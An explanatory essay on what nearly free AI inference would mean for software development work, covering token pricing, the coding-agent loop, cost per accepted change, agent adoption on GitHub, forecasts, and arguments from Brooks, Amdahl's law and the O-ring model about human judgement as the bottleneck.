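# What nearly free AI inference would do to software development work

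## How coding agents use tokens and how code becomes a release

Software development is the work of deciding what a program should do, writing it, testing it and keeping it running. Since 2022 developers have given a growing part of that work to large language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text and code and produce new text and code on request. Running a trained model is called inference, and it costs money every time because it occupies expensive chips. The price of having a model do a given piece of work has been falling several-fold a year. If that continues, inference for coding will become nearly free. How this would change development work depends on what a developer pays for when a model writes code, and on how much of the work of producing a working program that payment covers.

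### Tokens and their prices

Models process text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page, where the company sets out the rates for its Claude models, a token comes to roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Providers quote prices per million tokens and charge different rates for different kinds. Input tokens make up the text that goes into the model, and output tokens make up the text that comes out. Cached input tokens are input that the provider's machines processed a short while ago, so that they can reuse the earlier computation, and the provider sells them at a steep discount. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, works out a charge by applying the right rate to each kind and adding up the results:

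token cost = (fresh input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Output tokens are the most expensive kind because a model has to generate them one at a time. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the more expensive models on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list in November 2026. Its price per million tokens was $8 for fresh input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output, so one output token cost as much as 100 cached input tokens.

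Many developers never saw these rates because they paid a flat monthly subscription, but that has been changing. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026) reported in April that GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, was moving towards token-based credits, and that OpenAI had introduced token pricing for Codex in its business plans.

### The agent loop

A chatbot usually runs its model once to answer a question, while a coding agent runs its model repeatedly and uses a program called the harness to carry out commands on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the working directory and the developer's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message, which ends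 the loop, or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example in which the user asks for the failing tests in a file called auth.ts to be fixed. On the first pass, the model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three succeed. On the fourth, it writes only a sentence reporting the fix. If the tests had failed again, the new error messages would have been added to the prompt and the loop would have continued. Larger jobs often begin with a written plan and can take dozens of tool calls.

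What makes this expensive is that the model carries no memory from one run to the next. For the fourth pass to make use of the file that the second pass opened, the harness has to send the file's contents again, along with everything else that has happened so far. If the opening prompt has p tokens, each pass adds d tokens of file contents, test results and the model's own text, and the loop takes n passes, then

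total input = n × p + d × n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of passes. If an agent starts with a 50,000-token prompt and adds 10,000 tokens on each later pass, the model will have processed 2 million tokens after 16 passes. Only 200,000 of those are distinct, and the other 1.8 million are repeats. Doubling the job to 32 passes would bring the total to about 6.6 million.

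Because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, the provider can cache its computation for the copied part and reuse it. Bolin notes that the computing work then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Changing the model or the tool list in the middle of a job prevents this reuse, and the provider has to process the whole prompt again. The context window also limits how long a prompt can be. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, which may lose instructions the developer gave early on.

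Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the token use of coding agents in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models, all from 2025, on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set that pairs bug reports with the code they concern. Each model attempted each problem four times. An attempt used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle that the model answers in one go. Input accounted for most of the difference. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 30% of the passes went on exploring the code, 34% on making and refining the fix, 17% on testing it, and the rest on setup and tidying up. Rereading cached material cost the most in every phase, despite its low price.

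### What one task costs

The job of 16 passes can serve as a worked example, using the prices Anthropic publishes for its model Claude Opus 5. The token counts are illustrative round numbers, with 50,000 tokens of output added.

| Kind of token | Quantity | Price per million | Cost | Cost at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.50 | $0.90 | $0.09 |
| Fresh input | 200,000 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
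| Output | 50,000 | $25.00 | $1.25 | $0.125 |
| Total | 2,050,000 | | $3.15 | $0.315 |

Without caching, the same job would cost $11.25. Anthropic also charges more for storing fresh input in the cache, $6.25 per million tokens instead of $5, so the total rises to $3.40 if the agent stores all of it. At the rates for newer models, the same token counts would cost $2.16 with Claude Opus 5.5, $4.32 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $1.08 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Output is the largest cost here, whereas rereading was the largest in the runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed. The mix of token types varies a good deal between real jobs.

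The median software developer in the United States earned $135,980 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. That is about $65 an hour before the employer adds benefits and payroll taxes. The $3.15 job costs as much as about three minutes of that developer's pay, and would cost as much as about 17 seconds if all token prices fell to a tenth of their current level.

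Whether the tenfold price cut matters therefore depends on what else the task requires. Suppose the developer spends 20 minutes reading and trying out the agent's change, which costs about $21.70. The whole task then costs about $24.80 before the price cut and $22 after it, a saving of 11%. Free tokens would save only 13%. If nobody needs to look at the change, the tenfold cut lowers the task's cost by 90%, which may make it worthwhile to run a job a thousand times a day.

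### Three different things called "cost"

Much of the confusion about cheap AI comes from mixing up three quantities. The simplest is the list price per token. Each model has its own, which can stay the same for as long as the model is available, and a buyer who switches to a better model may pay more per token.

Price at fixed capability is the cost, on a given date, of using the cheapest model that reaches a set level of performance. This price has fallen fast. Andrew Ng's letter *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* puts the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 line at $36 per million tokens in March 2023 and $4 about 17 months later. A more recent example comes from the benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Claude Fable 5.1, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, scored 32.4% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Claude Opus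 5.5 scored 45.5% at $4 and $20. A buyer satisfied with Fable 5.1's coding performance can therefore get better performance for 60% less per token of fresh input or output. A buyer who wants the strongest model saves only 20%, because Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. These comparisons are approximate because the models may use different numbers of tokens to earn their scores. A strict measure would compare the total cost of running each model on the same tasks.

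What an employer ultimately cares about is the cost of a finished task. For code this means the cost per accepted change:

cost per accepted change = (token cost + cost of human checking) / share of changes accepted

Dividing the cost per attempt by the share of changes accepted accounts for the cost of rejected changes. In the example, if the developer accepts half of the agent's changes, each accepted change costs about $50. Cutting token prices tenfold lowers that to $44. Raising the accepted share to three-quarters at the original token prices lowers it to $33.

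The number of tokens used per task also varies widely. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. When one model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the models often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also used more tokens on problems that none of them could solve than on those that all of them could, apparently because they could not reliably recognise when a problem was beyond them.

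Some of this waste is avoidable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that for some tasks a more careful specification cuts token use substantially. OpenAI suggests that training can also help, describing GPT-6 Astra as built to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. Either approach can lower the cost of a finished task even if the price per token doesn't change.

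### From lines of code to a release

An accepted change goes through several more stages before it reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 developers, describes these stages. A developer writes lines of code in files and periodically groups related edits into a commit, which has a short description and which the team can later undo. On a project with several people, each works on a separate branch, a parallel version of the code, so that unfinished edits don't interfere with the others' work. When a branch is ready, its developer opens a pull request, which proposes adding it to the main version. Colleagues review the proposal, ask for changes if they see problems, and eventually merge it or turn it down. The team later packages the merged code as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and users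 can install it.

Each stage combines many small pieces into fewer, larger ones, and each takes work. Before the first stage, the team has to agree on what to build, usually in a written task description called an issue. Later, someone has to judge whether a pull request does what it should and fits with the rest of the program, and whether the whole program is ready to release.

Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of AI tools by how far along this chain they reach. The first is autocomplete, which arrived with GitHub Copilot in June 2022 and suggests the next few lines as the developer types. It speeds up writing code but doesn't change the later stages. The second, available from early 2025, is agents that edit several files and run tests while the developer watches, corrects and approves. They also give some help with preparing commits and pull requests. The third is agents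 that work alone. Since May 2025, developers have been able to assign an issue to GitHub's agent, which starts up on a remote machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request for the developer to review.

The boundary between live and unattended use has since blurred, because products such as Claude Code and Codex allow both. Agents also take on larger jobs now. Anthropic reports that in its own testing Claude Fable 5.2 worked for days on loosely specified engineering tasks and coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand, each using its own tokens. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, however, even agents that work alone stop at the pull request. People still review it, decide whether to merge it, and prepare the release. The study found much smaller gains in releases than in commits.

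People who agree on these mechanics still disagree about what nearly free inference would do. Some expect it to restructure coding work quickly, because agents can already take a task from description to pull request for a few dollars, and that cost is disappearing. Others think human judgement will limit the change. In their view, the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process, is deciding what to build and checking what comes back, and cheap tokens do little for either. A more hopeful group expects cheaper software to create more work for developers, because people will want far more of it. Still others doubt that inference will become nearly free in terms of total spending. They expect the token bill, which is the price per token times the number of tokens used, to stay large because agents' token use will grow as fast as the price falls.

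## The case that cheap tokens will quickly restructure coding work

People who expect rapid change point out that a firm can pay for software work in developer hours or in tokens, and that token prices fall several-fold a year while wages do not. They add that agents can already do tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and that few laws stop a firm from handing those tasks over. They conclude that firms will replace developer hours with tokens as soon as managers learn how, and that competition will push slower firms to follow.

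### Paying for tokens instead of hours

The claim about day-long tasks has reasonable support. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers a random sample of individual Codex users. By May 2026, about 81% had given the agent at least one task that would take a person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had given it one that would take more than eight hours. But a language model estimated those times, and the figures include tasks whether or not the agent completed them.

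METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that AI can reliably complete. That length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. Going from four minutes to an eight-hour day takes about seven doublings, or a little over two years at the faster pace. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

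The legal premise holds for much of the industry. In most countries, anyone may write and sell a program without a licence, whereas doctors and lawyers need one to practise. Software for aircraft and medical devices is an exception because regulators must approve it.

If all this is right, a firm saves money by using an agent whenever

token cost < developer's hourly cost × (hours to do the task − hours to supervise the agent)

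If an eight-hour task needs two hours of supervision, at the median developer's $65 an hour, the firm saves money as long as the tokens cost less than $390. The job priced at $3.15 in the previous section could use a hundred times as many tokens and still save money. For a 15-minute task that needs ten minutes of supervision, the limit is only about $5.40.

Tokens are already cheap enough for large tasks, so whether an agent is worth using depends on how many hours of supervision it needs. Further price cuts matter most for small jobs, agents that run around the clock, and tasks that an agent gets right only after many attempts.

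### One engineer against two million prompts

The argument from repetition is based on the number of attempts that cheap tokens allow. In *The industrialization of IT* (2025), Benn Stancil compared the cost of an entry-level engineer in San Francisco, about $250,000 a year, with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the best coding model at the time. A prompt of 50,000 tokens with a reply of 5,000 cost a little over 11 cents. Someone who sent one every 15 seconds, day and night, would send about two million a year and pay $237,000.

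Stancil thought the engineer would probably win, because the model would produce about a billion lines of unwieldy code with serious security errors and couldn't determine what to build. But Stancil also thought the contest was as favourable to the engineer as it would ever be. Models would get better and cheaper. Engineers who work in teams lose time to meetings and to reading each other's code. And agents were still using tools and programming styles designed for people. Stancil expected firms to rebuild codebases so that thousands of agents could work on separate parts at once, even if that meant repeating code that a human programmer would write only once.

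Stancil compared a hypothetical 2030 team of 20 people, costing at least $5 million a year, with four people overseeing agents that make 800 requests a second. The second team would cost half as much, assuming prices fall a thousandfold in five years and each request becomes twice as efficient. If prices fell only a hundredfold, the requests alone would cost $15 million. The four supervisors could use fewer requests, but nobody knows how many it would take to do the work of the other 16 people.

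The value of repetition has a simple formula. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds at a task 20% of the time, 20 attempts have a 98.8% chance of producing at least one success. At $3.15 each, they cost $63, about an hour of the median developer's pay. At a tenth of the price, $63 would buy 200 attempts, enough for a 98.2% chance of at least one success on a much harder task where the agent succeeds only 2% of the time.

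The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and attempts by the same model often aren't. Suppose the agent can never do 30% of a firm's tasks, and succeeds 28.6% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 20%, but 20 attempts at every task solve only about 70% of them, and further attempts add almost nothing. This worry is realistic because the software problems that Bai and colleagues gave to eight models included some that none of the models could solve.

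The firm also needs a cheap way to find an attempt that works. At a 20% success rate, it takes five attempts on average to get a good one, and the tokens for those cost about $16. If a developer has to spend 20 minutes checking each attempt, that adds about $108. If an automatic test can discard the failures, the developer checks only one change, and the total drops from about $124 to $37. A later section covers how often such tests can be trusted.

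Stancil also had in mind a different kind of repetition, in which an agent takes 100 steps forward and 99 back, two million times, which would leave it two million steps ahead. But the margin is small. An agent that takes 99 steps forward for every 100 back will ruin a program at the same speed, so here too the firm needs some way to recognise a backward step.

### Software as a capital-intensive business

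The technology investor Tunguz (2026) argues in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* that software is turning into "capital-intensive manufacturing". In a capital-intensive industry, such as steelmaking, equipment accounts for a large share of costs, and a firm expands mainly by adding machines. Software developers, by contrast, have needed little more than a laptop. Tunguz's evidence comes from figures OpenAI published about its own staff.

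OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation by agent usage used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Tunguz puts the median in late March at $14 a day, which would make the rise about fortyfold in under five months. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

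Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, more than the median American developer earns. If an ordinary employer spent that much on tokens for each developer, tokens would make up about 53% of the combined cost of tokens and wages.

There are good reasons not to generalise from this. OpenAI makes the models its researchers use, and the figures value that use at list prices, not at what it costs the company. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 days measure running time, equal to 24.8 hours of agents running, often in parallel, for each eight-hour human day. An agent that runs for six hours without making progress still adds six hours to the total. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind such measures.

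The claim is also hard to reconcile with nearly free inference. If token prices fell tenfold and usage stayed the same, the $600 would become $60, and the tokens' share of the combined cost would drop from 53% to about 10%. Spending on software becomes more capital-intensive only if token use grows faster than prices fall. Token use clearly grew that fast at OpenAI in 2026. Whether it does at other firms depends on how much useful work they can find for additional agents.

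### Chains of steps and redrawn jobs

So far the argument has treated each task separately, but developers do their work in sequences, and this affects how much a firm gains. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The third possibility is a chain, in which AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time is then

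time to instruct the AI and check the result / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right.

Suppose, for illustration, that a change to a program takes five steps, such as finding the relevant code, designing the fix, editing the files, writing tests and drafting the pull request, and that each round of instructing and checking takes 20 minutes. With these numbers, the result depends strongly on reliability.

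| AI's success rate at each step | Human time, checking every step | Human time, one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 minutes | 640 minutes |
| 60% | 167 minutes | 257 minutes |
| 80% | 125 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 95% | 105 minutes | 26 minutes |

Below a success rate of about 67%, the chain wastes time because it fails so often. As the rate rises above that, the chain quickly becomes much better than checking every step.

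Chains can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a developer could design the fix by hand in ten minutes, half the time it takes to instruct an AI and check its design. Designing it by hand would split the chain in two, and each half would need its own check. At a 95% success rate, the whole change would take about 54 minutes of human time, compared with 26 if the AI also did the design. For the same reason, jobs gain more when the steps that suit AI come one after another than when difficult steps separate them.

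The largest gains come when firms also change who does what. In the model, a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and passing work from one person to another takes time. One of the paper's examples has a short step that needs an expert and a longer one that doesn't. Without AI, the cheapest arrangement is to use two specialists, which costs 18 units. As AI improves, it first takes over executing the easy step, and the cost gradually falls to about 12.5. If the firm kept the two jobs separate, the cost could never fall below 12, even with perfect AI. But once the AI succeeds about 77% of the time at a task of standard difficulty, it becomes cheaper to join both steps into one chain supervised by a single, less skilled worker. The cost falls to about 4 when the success rate reaches 90%, and to 2 with perfect AI.

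People who expect rapid change can use this to explain why gains have been modest so far. Firms may benefit little while they fit AI into existing jobs, then quickly benefit much more once it is reliable enough to justify creating new ones.

The model counts only the cost of labour, so inference is already free in it and a lower token price would change nothing. Reliability does affect the result, and cheap tokens may improve it somewhat by making repeated attempts affordable. If an agent gets a step right 60% of the time, and an automatic test can tell when it has, three independent attempts raise the success rate to 93.6%. In the five-step example, that cuts the human time for a chain from 257 minutes to 28. The case for combining repetition and chaining is much stronger than the case for either alone, but it depends on having a good test for every step.

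The model also assumes that checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking the end of a short one. This is doubtful for software, because a reviewer may have to work out what the agent did along the way. As evidence for the model, Demirer and colleagues combined descriptions of tasks in many occupations with data on how people use Claude. They found that a step is more likely to be done by AI when the steps next to it are too. This fits the model, but a language model supplied the order of the steps, and the data don't show how much time or money the chains saved.

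### How fast agents have spread

Agents have reached developers quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied 128,018 active projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, leaving out very small projects and those that few people had bookmarked. They looked for traces of agents, such as commits signed by an agent and files of instructions for agents. By 21 February 2026, 22.2% of the projects had such traces. Because developers can hide them, the researchers also made a rough upper estimate of 28.7%. Adoption had been extremely limited in 2024.

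Growth sped up around the release of Claude Code in February 2025 and again in May, slowed somewhat in the autumn, and picked up sharply at the start of 2026. Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it.

However, projects that try agents don't necessarily reorganise work around them. In the typical project with signed agent commits, agents had helped with only 6.7% of commits since the project adopted them. Larger projects were more likely than small ones to have instruction files for agents, but agents accounted for a smaller share of their commits. Among the youngest tenth of projects, 26% had instruction files or similar traces of agents, compared with 8% of the oldest tenth. These figures leave out private company code, where most paid development takes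 place, and they describe agents that are now most of a year old.

### Forecasts and their record

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

The forecast was too early for the industry as a whole. The twelve months ended a few weeks after Robbes and colleagues collected their data, when at least seven in ten of the projects they studied had probably not adopted agents. Hidden use is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The forecast came roughly true at Anthropic, one of the firms best placed to fulfil it. The Next Web put Claude's share of the company's code at 80% in June 2026, and The Decoder has put it at over 90%.

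Some sceptics have also brought their forecasts forward. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI progressed in mathematics, from failing at school-level competitions to solving famous open problems. He argues that AI research suits these systems even better, because it rewards persistence on well-defined problems with measurable results and needs little new theory.

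Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded later the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance above 50%. They disagree about whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and data stays roughly fixed. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence that it can. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That date may have moved closer, since Erdil and a colleague discussed in an earlier interview with Patel why human-level AI would take another three decades.

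Neither forecast is really about ordinary software jobs. Coding work could change completely long before 2040 without the full automation Erdil has in mind, and Patel doesn't think current models can replace office workers. When a reader who uses AI at work every day objected to the essay that "this is not what I am seeing at all", Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models still lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity, and that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The rapid progress Patel predicts would have to come from better models, not just from cheaper tokens for current ones.

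### What the share of AI-written code leaves out

Even if Amodei's forecast had come true everywhere, that would have been weak evidence of how much labour coding still required. If a team of developers keeps writing 1,000 lines a week while its agents add another 9,000, AI writes 90% of the code but the developers work as many hours as before. Agents do tend to write more. In the GitHub data, the median commit made with an agent's help added 31 lines, compared with 11 for people working alone.

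AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its work to the same degree. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged, but that it did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, a problem discussed in the next section.

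METR later spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

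People who expect rapid change have better evidence than the share of code. At OpenAI, tokens have directly replaced hours of skilled work. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents. One team stopped holding the sessions and now spends the time on other improvements. OpenAI's staff in business roles now do some programming themselves, and engineering or coding makes up over a quarter of their work with Codex. The chaining model predicts this kind of shift between jobs.

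The remaining human effort is harder to measure. OpenAI examined tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that its agents completed successfully. In more than half of them, a researcher had stepped in at least once. The count of interventions doesn't distinguish between typing one sentence, in which case the agent saved nearly a day of work, and spending an afternoon reading code to find out what had gone wrong, in which case it saved much less.

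## The case that human judgement limits what cheap code can change

People who doubt that coding work will change quickly think developers mainly decide what a program should do and make sure it works that way, and that writing the code was always a smaller part of the work. If they are right, free code would save firms much less than the fall in token prices suggests.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

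Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, argue this view most fully in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). They describe development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". In Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary, deciding includes framing the problem, specifying requirements, setting priorities and planning. Executing means designing and implementing the code, and delivering covers testing, integration, deployment and maintenance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is compressing execution, but they think deciding and delivering resist automation "in a way that will not be overcome by capability improvements alone".

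Narayanan and Kapoor based this on what engineers say about their own work, rather than on surveys of how developers spend their time. A survey may show that developers spend hours in meetings or on debugging, but not what they do there or why AI couldn't do it. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor name three bottlenecks. Developers have to decide and specify what to build. They have to verify what they deliver and answer for it. Both require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the environment, which is the third bottleneck.

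An agent can add a button to a weekend project in minutes, but in a large company very little of the work is writing code. As Mastykarz (2026) points out in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, a developer first has to find out which service should own the button's function, whether an interface for it already exists, why nobody has added it before, what security rules apply and which other systems it might affect.

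Narayanan and Kapoor expect specification and verification to stay with people, for different reasons. Requirements depend on users' needs, market demand, the organisation's priorities and, increasingly, regulation. Teams that rush specification usually create more problems later, whether they are building software, bridges or aeroplanes. On verification, they argue that a human team remains accountable for what it ships, and that today's AI is too unreliable for a firm to release critical software without fully understanding and testing it.

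The argument about delivery has a gap. If people must check code because today's models are unreliable, then more reliable models would reduce the need for checking and remove the bottleneck. The claim that better capabilities won't remove it holds only if accountability requires human checking even when the AI rarely makes mistakes. The evidence for the three bottlenecks is also subjective, because it comes from engineers' own accounts of which parts of their work AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor do have one stronger piece of evidence, a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found much smaller gains in releases than in code.

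### Brooks's essential and accidental complexity

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks, a computer scientist who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, divided the complexity of software into two kinds, essential and accidental. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. A payroll program has to handle every tax rule, contract and exception that applies to a firm's staff, whatever language its developers use. Accidental complexity comes from the tools, such as a language that makes programmers manage the computer's memory by hand.

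Brooks thought that earlier inventions had already removed much of the accidental work, and predicted that no single new one would make developers ten times as productive within a decade. He reasoned that removing all the remaining accidental work would make development ten times as fast only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of the effort, and he believed it took up less.

Programmers have repeated the point ever since. Bowley's *Coding has never been the bottleneck* collects examples, including a 2009 sticker of monkeys hammering on keyboards. But Bowley accepts that coding speed can hold back a small team, or one in the early stages of exploring an idea.

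Brooks's division and the sandwich differ on design. Brooks counted it as essential, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it in the layer that AI is compressing. If agents can now both design and write programs, they have already taken over some of the work that Brooks thought no tool would remove.

Brooks also held that the hardest part of building software is deciding exactly what to build, and he recommended quick prototypes because clients rarely know what they want until they have tried something. Cheap code makes prototypes cheaper to build. A team that can build three versions of a feature in an afternoon can let users try all three, and may spend less time arguing about requirements beforehand. Nearly free inference could therefore also shorten the time it takes to decide what to build, although someone still has to interpret the users' reactions and choose.

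### How much time free code would save

Brooks's arithmetic is an instance of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how much faster a computer gets when only part of its work speeds up. If coding takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to build a feature. An agent that writes it five times as fast makes the whole job 1.32 times as fast. If coding becomes instantaneous, the whole job becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast. A team that used to finish ten features a month would finish about 14, and no further improvement in coding could raise that. This speedup depends on time rather than token prices, and agents already write code quickly for a few dollars, so cheaper tokens add little unless they also shorten other tasks.

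Dubach applies the law to software in a blog post but understates this limit, putting coding at 25% to 35% of the development lifecycle and the greatest possible improvement at 15% to 25%. A firm would gain roughly that much if coding became twice as fast. If coding took no time, the gain would be between 33% and 54%.

The limit also depends heavily on the share of time that coding takes, and estimates of that share differ widely. The study Narayanan and Kapoor cite, *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues, 2019), analysed 5,971 survey responses from developers at Microsoft. In a sentence from their essay quoted in PulseAugur's *Code writing not bottleneck; human understanding is key for developers*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that earlier research put coding at anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time.

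A 2011 study by Goncalves and colleagues, cited in *The Anatomy of a Successful Student Scrum Team* (2026), found the lowest share in that range. Developers spent 9% of their time writing code, 45% collaborating and 32% looking for information. *Time Warp* (2025) found that developers at Microsoft spent about 11% of their time coding and said they would ideally spend 20%. By contrast, developers whom researchers watched at work spent 32.3% of their time coding, according to Never Work in Theory's *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2015).

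| Estimate | Share of time spent coding | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Goncalves and colleagues | 9% | 1.10 times |
| *Time Warp* | 11% | 1.12 times |
| Meyer and colleagues | 15% | 1.18 times |
| Never Work in Theory | 32.3% | 1.48 times |
| Highest earlier estimate | 61% | 2.56 times |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey by the software company JetBrains in which developers spent more than 60% of their time on coding, including related work such as debugging and reorganising existing code. In the Microsoft survey figures that Wladawsky-Berger gives, developers spent 15% of their time writing or reading code, 14% debugging, 8% running tests and 2% on documentation. AI could make development at most 1.18 times as fast if it took over only the first of these, or 1.64 times if it took over all four. Agents in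 2026 can do all four, at least in part, so narrow definitions of coding understate how much time AI might save.

Other hours might shrink too. The same developers spent 15% of their time in meetings, 10% on email and 5% helping colleagues, partly because many people shared the work. If agents let a much smaller team do the same job, and that halved these hours, the total saving would be 54% and the limit would rise to about 2.2.

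The largest uncertainty is how much time developers will still spend understanding code. *Knowledge Activation* also cites a study of 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours, which found that they spent about 58% of their time working out what programs do. Agents can read and explain code, so some of that time may be saved. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that developers need to understand a program before they can answer for it, much of that work will remain, and a team that produces more code will have more to understand.

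### When the quality of one task affects the rest

Amdahl's law shows how much time automation saves, but people might use that time to do their remaining tasks better. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) work out what happens if they do. They build on the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As the economist Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Kremer considered products that have value only if every step goes well, so the effects of quality at each step multiply. If a product takes ten steps, about 90% of the products will be sound when each step goes right 99% of the time, but only about 60% will be when each goes right 95% of the time.

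In Gans and Goldfarb's version, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism.

Suppose a developer has eight hours to specify a feature, write it, check it and prepare it for release, and that the quality of each task equals the number of hours spent on it. If output is the product of the four qualities, spending two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If an agent writes the code at the same quality of 2, the developer can spend 2⅔ hours on each of the other three tasks, and output rises to about 37.9, or 2.4 times as much. For the same change, Amdahl's law gives only 1.33 times as many features, because it holds their quality constant.

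| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output | Output gained per extra hour of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| One | 2.67 | 37.9 | 14.2 |
| Two | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Three | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Four | none | 16 | 0 |

The last column shows the effect of adding a little more of the developer's time. Once agents have taken over two of the four tasks, that extra time adds twice as much output as it did at the start, so an employer has reason to pay more for it, and pay can rise under partial automation. The value of extra time falls back as agents take over the third task, and reaches zero when they can do everything.

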